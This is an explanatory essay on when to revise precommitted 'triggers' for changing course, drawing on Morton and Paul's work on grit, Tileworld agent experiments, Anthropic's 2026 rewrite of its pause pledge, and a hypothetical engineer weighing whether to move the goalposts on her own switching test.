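Persistence becomes stubbornness when a researcher keeps raising the ratio at which she would reconsider as her failures accumulate. Morton and Paul say that no acceptable standard allows a person to ignore compelling evidence that success is impossible or very unlikely. Committing to an aim doesn't erase earlier evidence. An adult who has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes can't reasonably expect a world-class running career just because they resolve to have one. Morton and Paul also suggest that people who live in poverty or face severe discrimination may do better to respond to bad news quickly. A researcher with three months of savings should probably set a lower ratio than a colleague with a permanent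 job.

*Grit* gives much less support to someone who wants to ignore a trigger about AI risk itself. Morton and Paul write about a person's confidence in her own success, and they set aside people who stop because they no longer value the goal. A researcher might reasonably persist with a method after several failures, but that doesn't justify demanding extra evidence before she accepts that the risk is lower than she thought.

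*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul leave it unclear how a person's deliberation before committing fits with her deliberation afterwards. This is a practical problem for triggers, because someone who writes "stop after two failures" before she starts, then decides midway that a committed person would wait for four, can describe any departure from the trigger as grit. She can avoid this by deciding how resilient to be before she starts and writing "four" then. If she has already widened the gap between her thresholds for entering and leaving to allow for what she would lose by switching, she also should not count that loss again as a reason for grit.

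### How often simulated agents should think again

Computer scientists have tested such policies on software agents that can run the same task thousands of times. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent scores by reaching them before they disappear. A "bold" agent finished its plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered at every opportunity.

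Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed. Bold agents did better when it changed slowly, because cautious ones spent too much time thinking. Cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because they soon noticed that a plan would fail. The advantage also depended on how long planning took. They also tested agents that reconsidered only in response to particular events, such as the target disappearing.

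A simpler, invented version shows why such events matter. Every hole is ten steps away. Thinking takes a fifth as long as a step, except in the last column, where it takes as long as a step. In the time it takes to move one step, an open hole has a 1% chance of closing in the slow world and a 10% chance in the fast one. The figures are the average time, measured in steps, that the agent takes to reach a hole that is still open.

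| Policy | Slow world | Fast world | Fast world, slow thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish every plan | 11.3 | 29.9 | 35.1 |
| Reconsider before every step | 12.8 | 25.7 | 76.1 |
| Reconsider only when the hole closes | 10.7 | 18.3 | 20.8 |

The cautious agent, which reconsiders constantly, beats the bold agent, which finishes every plan, only when the world changes fast and thinking is quick. If thinking is slow, the cautious agent takes more than twice as long as the bold one even in the fast world, because holes close while it thinks. Reconsidering only when the hole closes works best in all three columns, though the assumption that the agent notices at once favours this strategy. An agent using it would also miss a new hole that opened right beside it. People with triggers still need review dates for much the same reason.

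Researchers who repeated and extended the experiments with Tileworld found that how much agents gained by ignoring new options depended strongly on the environment. Later work proposed defining ideal reconsideration as deliberating exactly when doing so would change the agent's plan. No one can know beforehand whether deliberating will change a plan, but people can check how often their past reviews did. Someone who has reopened her career choice ten times in two years without changing anything is probably reopening it too often, while someone who makes a change at every review is probably waiting too long between reviews.

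For people working on AI, how much changes before they finish their current work matters more than how fast the field moves. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that some event makes a plan pointless. The chance is about 1.5% over a two-week experiment and 67% over three years of training. Someone running the experiment can ignore the news until it is finished, but someone in training needs a list of events that would make the training pointless, and ten minutes a month to check whether any has happened. Neither has to ask every week whether AI safety is the right career, which most people need a long time to think through.

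### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has rewritten one of the best-known triggers in AI. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls promises of this form "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company will delay its work if necessary to ensure this.

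Holden Karnofsky argues that such commitments let companies prepare for a danger before it arrives without slowing their work unnecessarily. He accepts that the early versions were rough. But he thinks AI companies should not wait for thorough analysis before committing to safeguards, since they do not wait for it before building larger systems.

Karnofsky also saw that vague triggers would become a problem as models improved. Anthropic's early policy, for example, listed as a danger a model that would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. While models failed easy tests, nobody had to decide what "substantially" meant. Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that a company could in principle run and use for important decisions, though they would be difficult and costly. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur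 through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. If a model passed, the company should assume that the danger might be real and act accordingly. He did not discuss enforcement and accountability, which proved to be the harder part.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published by the company, describes it as a comprehensive rewrite built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development. Transformer titled its account of the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

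The argument for the change is that a pause achieves little if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model. Karnofsky's paper even offers some support for this. In principle, he wrote, the damage a safeguard prevents should outweigh its drawbacks, including delays to useful AI. A pause prevents less damage when the company is in a close race than when it is far ahead.

The argument against the change is that a company is most likely to cut corners in a close race, so Anthropic withdrew the promise for the situation where it was most needed. The timing also looks bad, because models were far more capable than in 2023 and a pause would have been much more expensive, though it isn't clear that the old rule would soon have required one.

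How much the change matters depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company would have a significant lead in a quarter of the cases where its safeguards fell short, and would pause in 80% of those. The new promise would then produce a pause in 20% of all such cases, so the old one was better only if Anthropic would have kept it more than 20% of the time. Many people who disagree about the rewrite probably disagree about how often Anthropic would have kept the old promise.

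Holton discusses a puzzle by Gregory Kavka in which a person can earn a large sum by intending to drink a toxin that will make them ill for a day. They receive the money before they are due to drink, so by then they have no reason to go through with it. Similarly, a company that promises to pause can gain the trust of recruits, customers and governments straight away, while the sacrifice comes later, if ever. Holton thinks that anyone who does reconsider in the toxin case should decide not to drink. But he argues that people who rely on each other to reciprocate need to develop a habit of not reopening their commitments and get others to recognise it. By reopening its commitment to pause, Anthropic made its later promises less believable.

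Anthropic has continued to take precautions since it dropped the pledge. In August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, it also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for rivals to do the same. But the pauses were much narrower than a halt to training more powerful models, and Anthropic decided on them at the time rather than in advance.

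### Questions to ask about a revision

A person or company that rewrites a trigger nearly always claims to have learned something, and sometimes that is true. Four questions help tell learning from moving the goalposts.

Another test is whether people would have accepted the reason for reconsidering before they knew the result. An earlier document is the best evidence. Without one, a colleague who hasn't heard the result can judge the reason without knowing which way it points. Anthropic does fairly well on this test. The October 2024 version of its policy already said that it might lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same danger threshold without equivalent ones, so it didn't invent the argument in 2026. It does worse by Sun's rule of thumb, since competition is one of the main pressures a promise to pause has to withstand. Anthropic could reply that the pressure had become far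 greater than it expected, like the thirst in Holton's example. But it was already competing with OpenAI and Google in 2023.

*Would they also have used the reason to make the trigger stricter?* Suppose a researcher's stop trigger fires 80% of the time when she ought to stop, and she could find a plausible flaw in half of all test results. If she looks for flaws only when the trigger fires, and dismisses the results where she finds one, she will stop in only 40% of the cases where she should. Each objection may be sound, so she won't notice the bias by examining them one at a time. If Anthropic applied its argument in both directions, it would pause less readily in a close race and more readily with a large lead, when a pause has less of a downside. The revision still allows a pause for a company that is well ahead. It would be more convincing if it also promised to pause earlier in that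 case than the 2023 policy required.

Anthropic plainly gains from reconsidering its trigger, since it could lose customers and investors by pausing in a close race. Its reason for reconsidering may still be true, but a company that only wanted to protect its revenue would have given the same reason, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Outsiders have to judge the argument itself, preferably with help from people who would not benefit.

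Someone who revises a trigger by overwriting a private file loses the old version, so a year later nobody, including her, can compare it with the new one. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its policy public, which lets outsiders compare the promises.

Together, the answers suggest that Anthropic openly revised its promise for a reason it had partly foreseen, and that the revision favoured the company. Revising it openly was better than quietly deleting it or inventing an excuse at the time, but the commitment that remains is much weaker. Anthropic could still partly fix this by letting an outside body decide whether it has a "significant lead". Otherwise the company will judge for itself whether its promise applies, as OpenAI can with the clause in its Charter.

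### An engineer who wants to raise the bar

The engineer who tested AI models on her team's coding projects resolved to switch to checking AI research if a model twice completed at least 12 of 20 projects. Suppose a model completes 13 in June 2027 and 14 in December. These results meet her trigger, but she would rather stay in her current work, and she has two reasons for changing the trigger.

One complaint is that four of the 14 projects from December contain code that will be hard to maintain. If she counts those as failures, the score drops to 10 and the trigger doesn't fire. But she finds no mention of maintenance in her notes from before the test, and she admits she wouldn't have raised the model's score if it had completed only 10 projects but written unusually clean code. Priya also marked projects by people alongside the model's. When Priya applies the new standard to the 18 human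 projects that passed, she finds five that are hard to maintain, which is about the same share. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to her colleagues' work, so it gives her no reason to change the result.

Her other reason is that the team checking AI research has hired six people since October, so she might add little by joining it. This reason concerns the value of moving, not the test. In March she told her manager that she would move early if that team couldn't hire anyone, so she already treated its hiring as relevant when it favoured leaving. This is a much better reason than her first, but it still suits her, because she likes her present work and wants to keep doing it. Her manager may also want her to stay, and so is a poor judge of whether she should.

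She should ask the head of the checking team, who has the most to gain if she moves. If he says he needs her, she should go. If he says she would be more useful where she is, she can reasonably stay, but she should record that the trigger fired and that she changed the planned action. If she instead raised the threshold to 15, it would look from her records as if no model had ever passed her test.
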